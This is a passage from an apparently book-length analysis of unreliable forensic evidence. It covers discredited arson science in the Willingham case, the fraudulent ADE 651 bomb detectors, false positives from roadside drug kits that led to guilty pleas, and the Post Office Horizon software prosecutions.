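Many investigators resented the guide, and their main professional body, the International Association of Arson Investigators, resisted the scientific standard behind it. In 1996 a judge in an insurance dispute excluded the testimony of a fire investigator who had not properly documented his observations. On appeal, the association argued that courts should not apply the *Daubert* reliability test to fire investigators because their work was "less scientific" than the kind of evidence at issue in *Daubert*. For a while, some lawyers advised investigators to avoid the word "science" when they testified.

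This was an awkward argument for witnesses whose opinions could send people to death row. The association made it again in *Kumho Tire*, but in 1999 the Supreme Court extended *Daubert* to experts who rely on experience. In 2000 the association endorsed the guide. Carpenter and colleagues thought that by 2006 most investigators at least claimed to follow the scientific method, some only because they feared that judges would otherwise exclude their testimony. So the admissibility rules did more good here than they did with bite marks. But both cases that pushed the association toward the guide were civil suits, in which the parties can often afford their own experts. Defence lawyers in arson prosecutions frequently accepted the state's claim that someone had set the fire.

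### Cameron Todd Willingham

On December 23, 1991, Cameron Todd Willingham escaped a fire in Corsicana, Texas, that killed his three young daughters. At his trial the following August, the main expert witness was Manuel Vasquez, a deputy state fire marshal. "The fire does not lie," Vasquez told the jury. "It tells me the truth." He testified that puddle-shaped burns showed where someone had poured liquid, that the fire had started in three separate places, and that a wood fire could not have melted the aluminium strip under the front door.

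Carpenter and colleagues found that every sign Vasquez listed is normal after flashover. Wood fires, which he said never exceed 800 degrees, regularly get hot enough to melt aluminium. The three supposed starting points were parts of one continuous burned area. Vasquez also thought it suspicious that flames had come out of the front windows, but Willingham had said he broke those windows himself with a pool cue.

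Vasquez testified that he had investigated 1,200 to 1,500 fires and that nearly all of them were arson. According to his office's records, the average was about half. The Texas commission noted that local departments usually called the office when they already suspected arson, which may have encouraged its investigators to find it.

The prosecution had some other evidence. One debris sample, from the front doorway, tested positive for an accelerant, and Johnny Webb, a jail inmate, testified that Willingham had confessed to him. The jury sentenced Willingham to death.

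In early 2004 Gerald Hurst, a chemist and fire expert, reviewed the case for Willingham's lawyers and concluded that the fire had been an accident. On February 13 the lawyers faxed the state parole board and Governor Rick Perry's office an affidavit challenging the fire science. Mann reports in *What Perry Knew About Willingham* that another fax containing Hurst's findings reached Perry's office on February 17, 88 minutes before the execution. Prosecutors told the authorities that the findings were irrelevant because of Webb's testimony, according to the Innocence Project's *New Evidence Suggests Cameron Todd Willingham Prosecutor Deceived Board*. Texas's highest criminal court ruled that Willingham had not met the legal requirements for a claim of innocence based on new evidence, and the state executed him.

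Another Texas jury had sentenced Ernest Willis to death on nearly identical fire evidence. A federal judge overturned his conviction on other grounds, and the local prosecutor then had the fire science reviewed and dropped the charges. Willis was released from the same prison that October.

Texas officials continued to defend Willingham's conviction. Perry called him a "monster" and said in 2010 that "justice was served" (Hicks, 2010, *Forensic commission expert points to faulty conclusions in Willingham investigation*). In August 2010, the State Fire Marshal's Office wrote that it stood by the original investigator's conclusions, a position the commission called "untenable".

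Discrediting Vasquez does not prove Willingham innocent, which is the state's best argument. The 2006 reviewers went too far in stating flatly that the fire was not arson. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence* gives a more careful expert view, that investigators should have recorded the cause as undetermined. But the state had to prove that someone set the fire before it could prove who did. Without the signs of arson Vasquez cited, it would have had to rely largely on one positive sample and a jail inmate's account of a confession. Carpenter and colleagues warn that laboratories can detect petroleum from ordinary products such as furniture polish and insecticide. The inmate, Webb, later recanted, and the Innocence Project says that Willingham's lawyer was never told about this or about help Webb had received.

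### The Texas Forensic Science Commission

The Texas legislature created the commission in 2005 to investigate alleged negligence or misconduct in forensic work, but the commission had no money for its first two budget periods. Its nine members were seven scientists, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The governor appointed four of them and chose the chair. The commission could publish findings and recommendations but could not enforce them or rule on anyone's guilt.

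The Innocence Project filed a complaint about the Willingham and Willis cases with the Texas Forensic Science Commission in 2006, and the commission agreed in 2008 to investigate, according to the Innocence Project's *Background* (2009). It hired the fire scientist Craig Beyler, who reported in August 2009 that the arson investigation was faulty. Days before the commission was due to discuss his report, Governor Rick Perry replaced three of its members, and the meeting did not go ahead. Perry had refused to delay Willingham's execution, so he had a personal interest in the outcome. The commission's draft report the following year cleared the fire officials of negligence, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

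In its final report, in April 2011, the commission left the question of negligence open. It explained why the old signs were unreliable and made 17 recommendations, including a hearing in every arson case on the reliability of the expert evidence. That July, the state's attorney general, Greg Abbott, advised that the commission could not examine evidence tested or offered in court before September 2005, or work by laboratories that the state had not accredited. His advice prevented the commission from making a finding about either fire.

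To get around the ruling, the Innocence Project argued that the fire marshal's office had also been negligent later, by failing to tell the courts that fire science had changed. The commission had found that between 1991 and 2004 neither the office nor the Corsicana fire department told any judge or prosecutor about the change. But it decided that this failure was also outside its powers, and closed the inquiry in October 2011 without a finding on negligence.

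Even so, the fire marshal's office accepted all 17 of the inquiry's recommendations and agreed to review its old arson convictions with the Innocence Project of Texas. The state has since passed a law that helps prisoners challenge convictions based on discredited science. Lawmakers later widened the commission's remit, and it then reviewed bite-mark evidence.

### Whether investigators now do better

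Investigators have changed what they say. Until the late 1990s, each regional office of the Texas fire marshal had a single copy of NFPA 921. By 2011 every investigator had one, and the office said it would correct anyone who mentioned crazed glass in a report. That year Texas also adopted NFPA 1033, a standard under which investigators should have studied subjects such as fire chemistry beyond high school level. NIST reports that both documents are on the national registry of forensic standards. However, Beyler says in *Strengthening Fire and Explosion Investigation* that investigation units still need to put the scientific method fully into practice and have colleagues review their work.

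Fire investigators may have become more cautious about calling a fire arson, though the evidence is indirect. The Texas fire marshal's office classified 60 percent of the fires it investigated as arson in 1991 and 45 percent in 2004. The drop could mean that its investigators stopped mistaking accidental fires for arson, but arson may also have become less common, or local departments may have asked the office for help with different kinds of fire.

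Evidence about accuracy is harder to find. Carman developed a course that uses computer simulations to show how air moves through a burning room, and taught it to about 1,000 people. Many said they were more confident afterwards, but Carman reports no test of whether they had become better at finding where a fire began. In *Fire Investigation Origin Determination Survey*, Gorbett and Tinsley said they conducted their study partly because there was a lack of research on investigators' performance. The only earlier study they listed was the 2005 exercise.

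In 2017 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) reviewed the field. According to a passage quoted in *AAAS, a very broad science group, looks at arson investigators* (2017), a few minutes of burning after flashover can lead investigators to the wrong origin more than 75 percent of the time. Someone choosing a quarter of the room at random would do about as well. In its report, the AAAS also called for research to produce "ground truth" for investigators, according to YubaNet. Ground truth should be easier to get for fires than for bite marks or spies, because researchers can furnish a room, set it on fire and know exactly where and how the fire began.

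## Fake bomb detectors and roadside drug tests

A test with a known answer is even easier to set up for a bomb detector than for a fire. Someone hides explosive in one of four boxes while the operator is out of the room, the operator returns and uses the detector to pick a box, and they repeat this 20 times. An operator who was only guessing would find the explosive about five times, and would have roughly a 1 in 260,000 chance of finding it 15 times or more. In 2008 and 2009, Iraq's Interior Ministry spent £52 million on 1,500 hand-held detectors that had no realistic chance of passing such a test.

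American police use cheap chemical kits to identify drugs at the roadside. Unlike the bomb detectors, the kits react to the drugs they are meant to find, but they also react to many legal substances. Their makers tell users to confirm each result in a laboratory, but most drug cases end in a guilty plea before confirmation is required.

### A detector with no working parts

The Iraqi detector, the ADE 651, was a swivelling antenna on a plastic handle, with no battery. The operator was supposed to charge it with static electricity by walking about, then insert a card "programmed" for a particular substance. Its British maker, Advanced Tactical Security & Communications, claimed the device could find explosives, guns, ivory and truffles up to a kilometre away, even through walls. When the BBC asked Cambridge University's computer laboratory to examine a card meant to detect TNT, the laboratory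 found only the kind of tag shops use to prevent theft, worth two or three pence. The antenna was loose, so slight movements of the operator's wrist made it swing.

James McCormick, the company's owner, was a former salesman with no scientific training who copied an older fraud. In the 1990s an American firm sold about 1,000 "Quadro Trackers" to police departments and schools for up to $8,000 each. The firm's founder had first devised the tracker to find lost golf balls. The FBI obtained a permanent injunction against the device in 1996, but a jury acquitted the firm's principals of fraud, and imitations soon appeared. McCormick became a distributor for one of them, the Mole, in 2000. Its maker withdrew it a year later, after Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, found it useless. McCormick then put his own label on a golf-ball finder and sold it as a bomb detector.

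A colleague who asked McCormick whether the ADE 651 worked recalled him answering that it did what it was meant to do: "it makes money". The device cost about £150 to make, and Iraq paid an average of nearly £35,000 for each one, without competitive bidding. McCormick said his own price was £5,000 and the rest went on training and middlemen. He also said that 20 countries had bought the device.

These devices failed every proper test. Sandia tested several, and none did better than chance. In 2010 the Thai government tested the GT200, a British rival that its soldiers used, and it located the hidden sample in 4 of 20 trials. Another relative, Sniffex, failed at a public demonstration to find explosives when the user did not already know where they were. It also failed to respond when the US Navy drove two trucks carrying half a ton of explosives within 20 feet of it. The US military still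 bought eight Sniffex devices for $50,000.

In June 2009 the US Army X-rayed an ADE 651, concluded that it could not possibly detect explosives, and told American personnel in Iraq not to rely on it. That November the Iraqi army's Baghdad command announced that it had bought another hundred. Britain banned exports of the device to Iraq and Afghanistan in January 2010, the same month police arrested McCormick. A British court convicted him of fraud in April 2013 and sentenced him to ten years in prison. Gary Bolton, who sold the GT200, received a seven-year sentence.

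Despite all this, Iraqi security forces kept using the devices at checkpoints. Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi ordered them to stop only after a truck bomb killed about 300 people in the Karrada district of Baghdad in July 2016.

### Why buyers did not run a cheap test

Bribery partly explains why the fake bomb detectors stayed in use, since a buyer who takes a share of the price has a reason to avoid testing the product. Major General Jihad al-Jabiri, who ran the Iraqi Interior Ministry's bomb squad, told reporters that he didn't care whether the device was "magic or scientific" as long as it detected bombs. An Iraqi court later jailed him for corruption over the contracts.

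Even officials who took no bribes had reputations to protect once they had publicly defended the purchase. The interior minister, Jawad al-Bulani, said on television that the device had found more than 16,000 bombs, and he blamed the criticism on rival companies. A blind test could only have shown either that he was right or that his ministry had wasted £52 million and many people had died as a result.

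But bribery and embarrassment don't easily explain why a Belgian police district used an ADE 651 to look for drugs, or why American schools bought Quadro Trackers. Many operators seem to have believed in these devices. One Iraqi policeman said the ADE 651 did not work properly if he was tense, so he tried to relax and clear his mind. An operator who thinks this way will blame himself when the device fails. Al-Jabiri likewise blamed the ADE 651's failures on poor training.

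Operators learned very little from everyday use at checkpoints, because bombs were so rare that an antenna that never moved would have been right about nearly every vehicle. When the antenna did swing, police searched the car and usually found nothing worse than perfume or shampoo. McCormick explained this by claiming that fragrances contained traces of the explosive RDX. Police could also credit the device with any bomb they found during a search, and when a bomb got through, there might be no way to tell which checkpoint had missed it. Two *New York Times* employees with firearms licences ran a better test in 2009. They drove two rifles and ammunition through nine checkpoints that were using the device, and nobody stopped them.

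Iraq's government could have tested the ADE 651 in an afternoon, so its purchases do not fit economists' theories about markets in which buyers cannot judge quality. Most buyers who did test the device rejected it, as Israel did in about 2008.

### How a drug kit changes colour

An officer who finds white powder in a car can test it by dropping a little into a plastic pouch of chemicals that costs about $2 and watching for a colour change. A common cocaine kit contains cobalt thiocyanate, a pink liquid that turns blue when the cobalt binds to a nitrogen-containing part of the cocaine molecule. Many legal molecules have a similar part. More than 80 other compounds turn the liquid blue, including some acne medicines and household cleaners, according to ProPublica's *Busted*, an investigation published with the *New York Times Magazine* in 2016. A laboratory can distinguish these compounds from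 cocaine by identifying the whole molecule.

Roadside conditions and officers' mistakes also make the tests less reliable. Cold slows the chemical reaction, heat can prevent it, and flashing police lights make it hard to tell shades apart. In the first seven months of 2014, sheriff's deputies in Hillsborough County, Florida, recorded 15 false positives for methamphetamine because they misunderstood which colours counted as positive.

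Inventors patented the roadside drug-test pouch in 1973. A year later, the National Bureau of Standards warned that police should not use the kits as the sole evidence that something was a drug. Most American courts don't admit kit results at trial. However, Miller, Heaton and Sturges (2023) point out in *Guilty until Proven Innocent* that Georgia's appeals courts have let prosecutors prove a drug case with a kit and no laboratory confirmation.

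The Justice Department recommended in 2000 that drug test packages carry a warning about false positives. When ProPublica checked, three of the largest manufacturers had not printed one. After the reporters asked, one of the three manufacturers, Sirchie, added a line in capital letters saying that an approved laboratory must confirm all results.

### How guilty pleas removed the laboratory check

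In August 2010 Houston police found a white crumb on the floor of Amy Albritton's car, and the kit they tested it with turned blue. Albritton insisted she was innocent. Her court-appointed lawyer told her she could face two years in prison, or serve 45 days in the county jail if she pleaded guilty. She did so within 48 hours of her arrest. She lost her job managing an apartment complex, and with it the free apartment where she lived with her disabled son.

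Six months after the arrest, a chemist at the Houston crime laboratory tested the crumb and found it was not a drug. The laboratory had been emailing results like this to prosecutors for years, but most of the convictions had stayed in place. In July 2014 the district attorney's office wrote to Albritton at an old address. She learned the result from ProPublica's reporters the following summer, and an appeals court overturned her conviction in June 2016.

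A trial would have forced prosecutors to have the crumb tested. A guilty plea lets them skip that step, much as it can remove the check that is supposed to follow a facial recognition match. Miller and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Quattrone Center surveyed 18 prosecutors' offices and found that 16 accepted guilty pleas in drug possession cases before any laboratory test. Fifteen said that testing after a plea was extremely unlikely. Miller and colleagues also describe a 2011 study of one jurisdiction where prosecutors would offer to reduce a small felony case to a misdemeanour based on a positive kit result, and sent the sample to the laboratory only if the defendant refused.

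Money affects who gets a timely laboratory check. Cody Gregg, a homeless man in Oklahoma City, spent weeks in jail because he could not pay $50,000 bail, then pleaded guilty to cocaine trafficking and received a 15-year sentence. The laboratory later found no drug in the powder, which he said was milk from a food pantry. Deputies in South Carolina arrested Shai Werts, a college quarterback in Georgia, after testing white streaks on his car that he told them were bird droppings. He could afford a lawyer, and his laboratory result came back in eight days, while others in the area typically waited up to six months.

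Houston's mistakes came to light because its laboratory tested samples even after guilty pleas, which about 62 percent of American crime laboratories did not do, according to a 2013 federal survey. Prosecutors there found 251 convictions between January 2004 and June 2015 in which the laboratory had detected no controlled substance. The district attorney's count later reached 298, according to the ABA Journal's *298 Texas drug suspects pleaded guilty before lab tests*. CBS News reports that Harris County, which includes Houston, accounted for 33 of the country's 39 drug exonerations in 2014. Houston's kits are unlikely to have been so much worse than everyone else's that they explain this share. As prosecutors worked through the old cases, the county cleared another 48 people in 2016 and 10 in 2017, according to The Texas Tribune's *Fewer exonerations in Texas' Harris County drove national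 rate lower too* (2018).

The head of the Scott Company, which makes one of the kits, argued that an innocent person probably wouldn't plead guilty, while a dealer would love to have a plea. He also said he would have a laboratory confirm any positive result. ProPublica studied the 212 mistaken convictions that began with Houston police arrests. All the defendants had pleaded guilty, and 93 percent went to jail or prison. Some lawyers suspect that many such people meant to buy drugs and got something else. That may be true of some of the 162 defendants with drug-related criminal histories, but the other 50 had no such history.

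The innocent defendants also pleaded guilty faster, after a median of 4 days, compared with 22 days for people who had drugs but whose kit had shown the wrong drug or whose sample had the wrong weight. ProPublica concluded that innocent people often plead more quickly. Part of the gap may arise because innocent defendants who held out for long enough might get a laboratory result and never be convicted. People jailed because of a kit's result are under pressure to plead guilty, and the plea then hides the kit's mistake. Laboratories rarely tell the arresting officers about false positives, so the officers go on thinking the kits work.

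### How many people the kits falsely implicate

Nobody knows how often the kits are wrong nationally. ProPublica had to withdraw an error rate for Las Vegas because it had calculated the rate from a batch of known failures. Miller and colleagues made the most serious attempt at a national estimate, in three steps:

1. From FBI arrest records for 2010 to 2019 and a statistical model that filled the gaps, they estimated 1.55 million drug arrests a year.
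2. They surveyed police departments in the largest cities and towns of each state. In the 69 usable replies, after leaving out departments that used more accurate devices, colour kits featured in an average of 49.9 percent of drug arrests. That makes about 773,000 arrests a year.
3. They averaged seven figures, six from state laboratories and one from a published study, for how often a suspected drug turned out to contain no controlled substance. The average was 3.7 percent, which gives about 28,800 people a year.

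The last step is the weakest because the 3.7 percent covers everything police sent to these laboratories, whether or not an officer had used a kit. It could be too high for the kits if a positive result makes it more likely that a substance is a drug, or too low if weak cases end before the sample reaches a laboratory. The seven figures ranged from 1.3 percent in Wyoming to 6.6 percent in Virginia. Applying those two rates to 773,000 arrests gives a range of about 10,000 to 51,000 people.

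The $2 kit did not necessarily cause each of these arrests, either, since three-quarters of the departments that used kits said their officers typically tested after the arrest or citation. To get from arrests to wrongful convictions, Miller and colleagues simply assumed that 90 percent of the mistaken arrests ended in a conviction. An advocacy group, the Roadside Drug Test Innocence Alliance, paid for part of their work. The researchers' claim that the kits may be the largest known contributor to wrongful convictions in the United States is therefore plausible but far from established. Even the low figure of 10,000 people a year would be a large number.

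Local audits have found much higher error rates. In Savannah, Georgia, the laboratory found no drug in 6 of 39 samples that had tested positive, or 15 percent, though nobody recorded how police had chosen the cases. In the Massachusetts prison system the figure was 38 percent in one year. The reports call these figures "false positive rates", but they are the share of positive results that were wrong. A judge who ruled against the Massachusetts prisons in 2021 called the kit "only marginally better than a coin-flip". The kit is a poor basis for punishing a prisoner, but it is more accurate than that comparison suggests. If one item in ten contained drugs, a coin-flip would be wrong about 90 percent of the items it flagged.

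### The police case for the kits

Police use the kits because they are quick and cheap and laboratories can't keep up. Houston's laboratory received 22,000 drug samples in 2007 while budget cuts were reducing its staff, and some samples waited four years. In 2008 the Justice Department, which had once urged police to send all drug evidence to chemists, paid for a programme that trained officers to use the kits on a large scale. Its curriculum listed an "immediate plea agreement" among the possible benefits.

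The best argument for the kits is that officers without them may do worse. A negative result can spare someone an arrest, and an officer with no kit has to judge a powder by its look and packaging. Houston's police stopped using the kits in 2017, according to ProPublica's *Houston Police End Drug Tests That Helped Produce Wrongful Convictions*. Chief Art Acevedo said his officers would rely on their expertise, and the county's chief public defender warned that this might produce even more wrongful convictions. But by then prosecutors there had to wait for a laboratory report before accepting a plea, so an officer's mistake was less likely to become a conviction.

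Acevedo said he dropped the kits to protect officers, who might be exposed to the opioid fentanyl when handling drugs. He did not mention the wrongful convictions. His reasoning seems typical. In the Quattrone survey, none of the 15 departments that had stopped using kits in the previous five years gave inaccuracy as the reason. Twelve cited fentanyl, one cited "explosive" reactions in the kits, and two thought the kits a waste of money because the departments arrested and charged suspects whatever the result.

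Police could buy a better tool, the hand-held Raman spectrometer, which identifies a substance by how it scatters laser light and costs $20,000 or more. A large city may use 10,000 kits a year at about $3 each, according to Filter's *CO Renews Most of Its Historic Push to Reduce Harms* (2026), so a spectrometer could pay for itself fairly soon. But one device can't be in every patrol car, and it would still make some mistakes.

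### Rules that bring back the laboratory

Houston provides the clearest evidence that restoring the laboratory check makes a difference. In 2015 the district attorney, Devon Anderson, banned plea deals in drug possession cases until the laboratory had reported its results. Dismissals rose by 31 percent, which ProPublica attributes mainly to laboratory results that cleared defendants. But under the rule, people in custody typically waited three weeks to see a judge, long enough to lose a job or an apartment.

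Other places followed. A Texas state commission recommended laboratory confirmation in every drug prosecution, though it accepted that this would probably be expensive in a state with roughly 10,000 possession convictions a year (ProPublica's *Texas Panel on Wrongful Convictions Calls for Ending Use of Unverified Drug*). Prosecutors in Portland, Oregon, began requiring confirmation even after a guilty plea. They also reviewed cases since 2009 and found five wrongful convictions, which courts vacated (ProPublica's *Prosecutors in Portland Change Policy on Drug Convictions*).

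In March 2026, Colorado became the first state to ban arrests based solely on a roadside drug test kit, according to The Gazette's *Colorado becomes first state to ban arrests solely based on field drug* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1020* (2026) requires an officer who has used a kit to issue a summons instead of making an arrest, but only if the sole suspected offence is a low-level drug misdemeanour or a municipal possession charge. In these cases and in felony possession cases, the judge must tell defendants before they plead that kits can give false positives and that they have a right to ask for a laboratory test.

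The summons matters more than the warning, because people who are at home can more easily wait for a result. But unlike Houston's rule, the law doesn't require a laboratory test before a plea, and a defendant charged with a felony may still be in jail when the judge reads the warning. The warning also includes the false claim that the kits "have known error rates". The state's final analysis, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1020* (2026), projects the law's effects on public bodies but does not measure any change in arrests or convictions.

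The law does not cover prisons, where officials can punish people based on a kit's result without going to court. The working group behind the law learned that about 33 percent of positive results in Colorado's prisons were wrong. Massachusetts had reportedly stopped basing punishments on the kits after its prisons lost in court. Colorado's prison officials said they could not do the same because laboratory confirmation took too long and they had to keep drugs out. The group decided not to make any recommendation about prisons.

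## The Post Office's Horizon accounting system

When the British Post Office accused a branch operator of stealing, its main evidence was often a figure from its own accounting software, Horizon. The Post Office controlled the only record of how much money should have been in the till, so the operator had no other record to check that figure against. By contrast, when police arrest someone over a white powder, a laboratory may later test it.

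Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 operators between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, which summarises the public inquiry's first report. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites a reported figure of more than 900, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Published counts vary partly because the Post Office brought only about 700 of the cases, and public prosecutors and other bodies brought the rest.

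According to Mayer Brown's figures, convictions rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. Someone who doubted the software would have seen the rise as a warning, but someone who trusted it could see it as proof that Horizon was detecting thefts that had gone unnoticed under the old paper accounts.

### How a software fault became a debt

Most British post offices are run by subpostmasters, self-employed people who often have a shop in the same building. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, built by ICL, a British company that belonged to Fujitsu of Japan. Staff entered every stamp sale and pension payment at a terminal. At the end of each accounting period, the operator counted the cash and Horizon compared the count with its own figure:

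**expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out**

Horizon reported a shortfall if the till held less cash than expected. Anyone could recount the cash, but the expected figure came only from Horizon's records. If the software recorded a customer's cash payment twice, the resulting shortfall therefore looked the same as one caused by theft.

One such fault came to light in October 2015, when an operator serving Dalmellington, in Ayrshire, moved £8,000 from a main branch to an "outreach" service, a part-time counter elsewhere. Evidence in later litigation set out what happened:

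1. Horizon recorded £8,000 leaving the main branch in a pouch.
2. At the outreach counter, the operator scanned the pouch's barcode, and Horizon recorded £8,000 arriving.
3. The screen did not close as it should have, so the operator pressed Enter again, several times. Horizon recorded the same pouch as a new delivery each time.
4. After four entries, Horizon had recorded deliveries of £32,000. Only £8,000 had arrived, so the counter appeared to have lost £24,000.

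Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 duplicates of this kind at 88 branches, going back to 2010. The Post Office or the operators had already corrected nearly all of them. An older fault, named after a branch at Callendar Square in Falkirk, could hide a cash transfer from one of the counters involved, so that staff entered it twice. It affected about 30 branches between 2000 and 2006, when the Post Office was regularly prosecuting operators.

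The older standard contract required operators to make good any loss caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and any loss caused by their assistants. In practice, the Post Office demanded payment for any shortfall the operator could not explain. Operators also had to sign off their accounts before starting a new period. Some who could not pay recorded cash they did not have, hoping the error would correct itself. That is false accounting, a criminal offence, so a bug could lead an honest person to commit a crime that prosecutors could easily prove.

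Jo Hamilton, who ran the post office in a Hampshire village, rang the helpline over a shortfall of about £2,000, and it doubled as she followed the instructions she was given. The Post Office later charged her with stealing £36,000. It dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money, which her neighbours helped her raise.

### The presumption that the computer was right

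Before 2000, English prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record had to prove that the computer "was operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the record's accuracy. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces this rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal the rule without replacing it. The commission thought section 69 burdensome as computers grew more complex. It also relied on the view that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data, but Horizon's worst faults were not obvious and did not come from data entry. The Post Office had supported a change, telling the commission in a 1995 letter that it would struggle to prosecute unless courts presumed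 computer evidence to be accurate, according to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*.

Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect the following year, as Horizon was spreading across the country. Courts then applied a common-law presumption that a computer was working properly. A defendant can rebut it by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working. But the best evidence of a fault was usually in Fujitsu's records. As Computer Weekly noted, defendants had to say what was wrong with a system they couldn't access, while the Post Office, which had access through Fujitsu, had no similar duty to reveal what might be unreliable.

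Prosecutors did, however, have a general duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Post Office repeatedly failed to meet it. Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log, where its support staff could look up faults and how to deal with them, but defendants who had never heard of the log could not ask for it. The Post Office also had to pay Fujitsu for detailed transaction records beyond a yearly allowance, which gave it a reason not to request them.

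It is less clear how much the repeal itself contributed to the convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on the blog Post Office Scandal, says its author knows of no case against an operator in which anyone quoted the presumption. Section 69 had also been easy to satisfy. A reader of the blog with long experience as an expert witness recalls a case in which a Marks & Spencer store detective vouched for the computer. The Post Office could probably have found an employee to say that Horizon worked.

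Even without the presumption, the contract could put the burden of proof on operators. In 2007 the Post Office won a civil claim for about £25,000 against Lee Castleton, who had rung its helpline dozens of times about shortfalls at his branch in Bridlington. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. Castleton could not afford a lawyer or a computer expert. The court ordered him to pay costs of £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

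### What Fujitsu and the Post Office knew

Fujitsu's engineers knew about serious faults from the beginning. In 1998 an internal review criticised the code that handled branch accounts and recommended that managers consider rewriting it, but they decided not to. In 1999 the Post Office also recorded problems with the accuracy of accounting data during the live trial, then accepted the system on the understanding that the supplier would deal with them. Early in 2006 a Fujitsu support specialist wrote that the fault behind the Callendar Square losses had "been around for years" and was affecting several branches most weeks.

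The Post Office had a strong reason not to investigate Horizon further. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a Post Office manager, wrote an internal report defending the system. He advised that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, that it would have to halt its prosecutions if it showed any doubt about Horizon, and that people would ask about those already in prison. He was right about these consequences, but they were also good reasons to commission a review.

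A few weeks later, staff from both organisations discussed a new fault that made discrepancies vanish from the operator's screen while they remained in the central accounts. It had affected about 60 branches. The meeting notes included a warning that news of the fault could damage confidence in Horizon and affect current legal cases. On October 8, 2010, Post Office lawyers received a Fujitsu paper about the fault. Three days later the Post Office put Seema Misra on trial over a shortfall of about £74,000 at her branch in Surrey. Her defence had repeatedly asked for information about Horizon's problems, but the prosecution did not disclose the paper. A jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

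Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution in several cases. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that Jenkins had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. Jenkins told the inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. After Clarke's advice, the Post Office largely stopped prosecuting operators over Horizon shortfalls, but it did not disclose the advice to those already convicted. The advice became public only in 2020.

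These documents don't show that everyone involved knew Horizon was unreliable. Many prosecutors and managers may have believed their own side's assurances, and responsibility was spread across two large organisations. According to The Independent, the inquiry's chair concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty but kept saying it was accurate.

Nobody with the power to stop a Horizon prosecution stood to gain from finding a bug. In an ordinary English prosecution, the police investigate and a separate public service decides whether to go to court. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office was the supposed victim, ran the investigation and brought the charges. A former investigator told the inquiry that his team's bonuses depended partly on how much money it recovered. The Post Office also needed its accounts to be trusted by the public and by the banks and government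 departments that paid it to handle their business, and Fujitsu had its contract to protect.

### How the operators obtained the error log

The Post Office's helpline often told operators that nobody else was having trouble. In May 2009 *Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, reported on seven people who blamed Horizon for their losses. That autumn Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in north Wales in 2003, gathered operators in a Warwickshire village hall, and they formed a campaign group. Dozens of unexplained shortfalls soon came to light, and they were much harder to blame on individual dishonesty than a single case.

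Members of Parliament took up the cases, and in 2012 the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate. Their 2013 interim report disclosed two bugs. The Post Office said the report had found no system-wide problems, and it ended Second Sight's work in 2015.

Bates and about 550 others then sued together, which gave them funding and access to evidence that Castleton had lacked. A litigation funder would pay for lawyers and a computer expert in return for a share of any winnings, but would not have done so for a single claim of £25,000. A judge managing hundreds of similar claims could also examine Horizon itself and order disclosure about the whole system instead of one branch's transactions. The Post Office resisted handing over the Known Error Log, but the claimants eventually obtained thousands of its entries, along with Fujitsu's records of individual faults.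 Their expert, Jason Coyne, used these to trace bugs that no operator could have seen from a terminal.

A low overall rate of faults in Horizon can't establish that a particular operator stole, because theft is also rare. The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, overlooked this when he argued that Horizon handled so many transactions correctly that bugs could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that out of 10,000 branches, 10 have a dishonest operator and 50 have a large false shortfall in a given year. The software is then right about 99.5 percent of branches. But only 10 of the 60 operators with large shortfalls are thieves, so investigators who treat each shortfall as theft will be wrong five times out of six.

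In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser rejected the Post Office's reading of the contract, and the Post Office tried unsuccessfully to have him removed from the case. That December he ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and he compared the Post Office's defence of Horizon to insisting that the earth is flat. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the operator's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

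The claimants won the information they needed but very little money. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, of which lawyers and funders took about £46 million, leaving roughly £20,000 for each claimant. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the operators, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). An organisation that can spend this much can outlast almost any individual opponent, whatever the merits of the case.

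### The television drama, the 2024 Act and compensation

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that prosecuting these operators at all had been an affront to justice. Other appeals followed slowly because many of those convicted had lost the paperwork, could not face another court, or had died.

In January 2024 the broadcaster ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama. Newspapers and the public inquiry had already reported most of what it contained, but within days the government promised to clear the operators by law. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act received royal assent on May 24 and quashed convictions across England, Wales and Northern Ireland without individual appeals. Scotland passed its own law. Parliament had never passed an Act quite like this one, and ministers accepted that it might clear some people who really had stolen.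 That risk seems reasonable, given how many convictions rested on worthless evidence.

The Act left out prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system. The department prosecuted about 100 operators over alleged benefit fraud, with help from the Post Office, and had still not finished reviewing those cases in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

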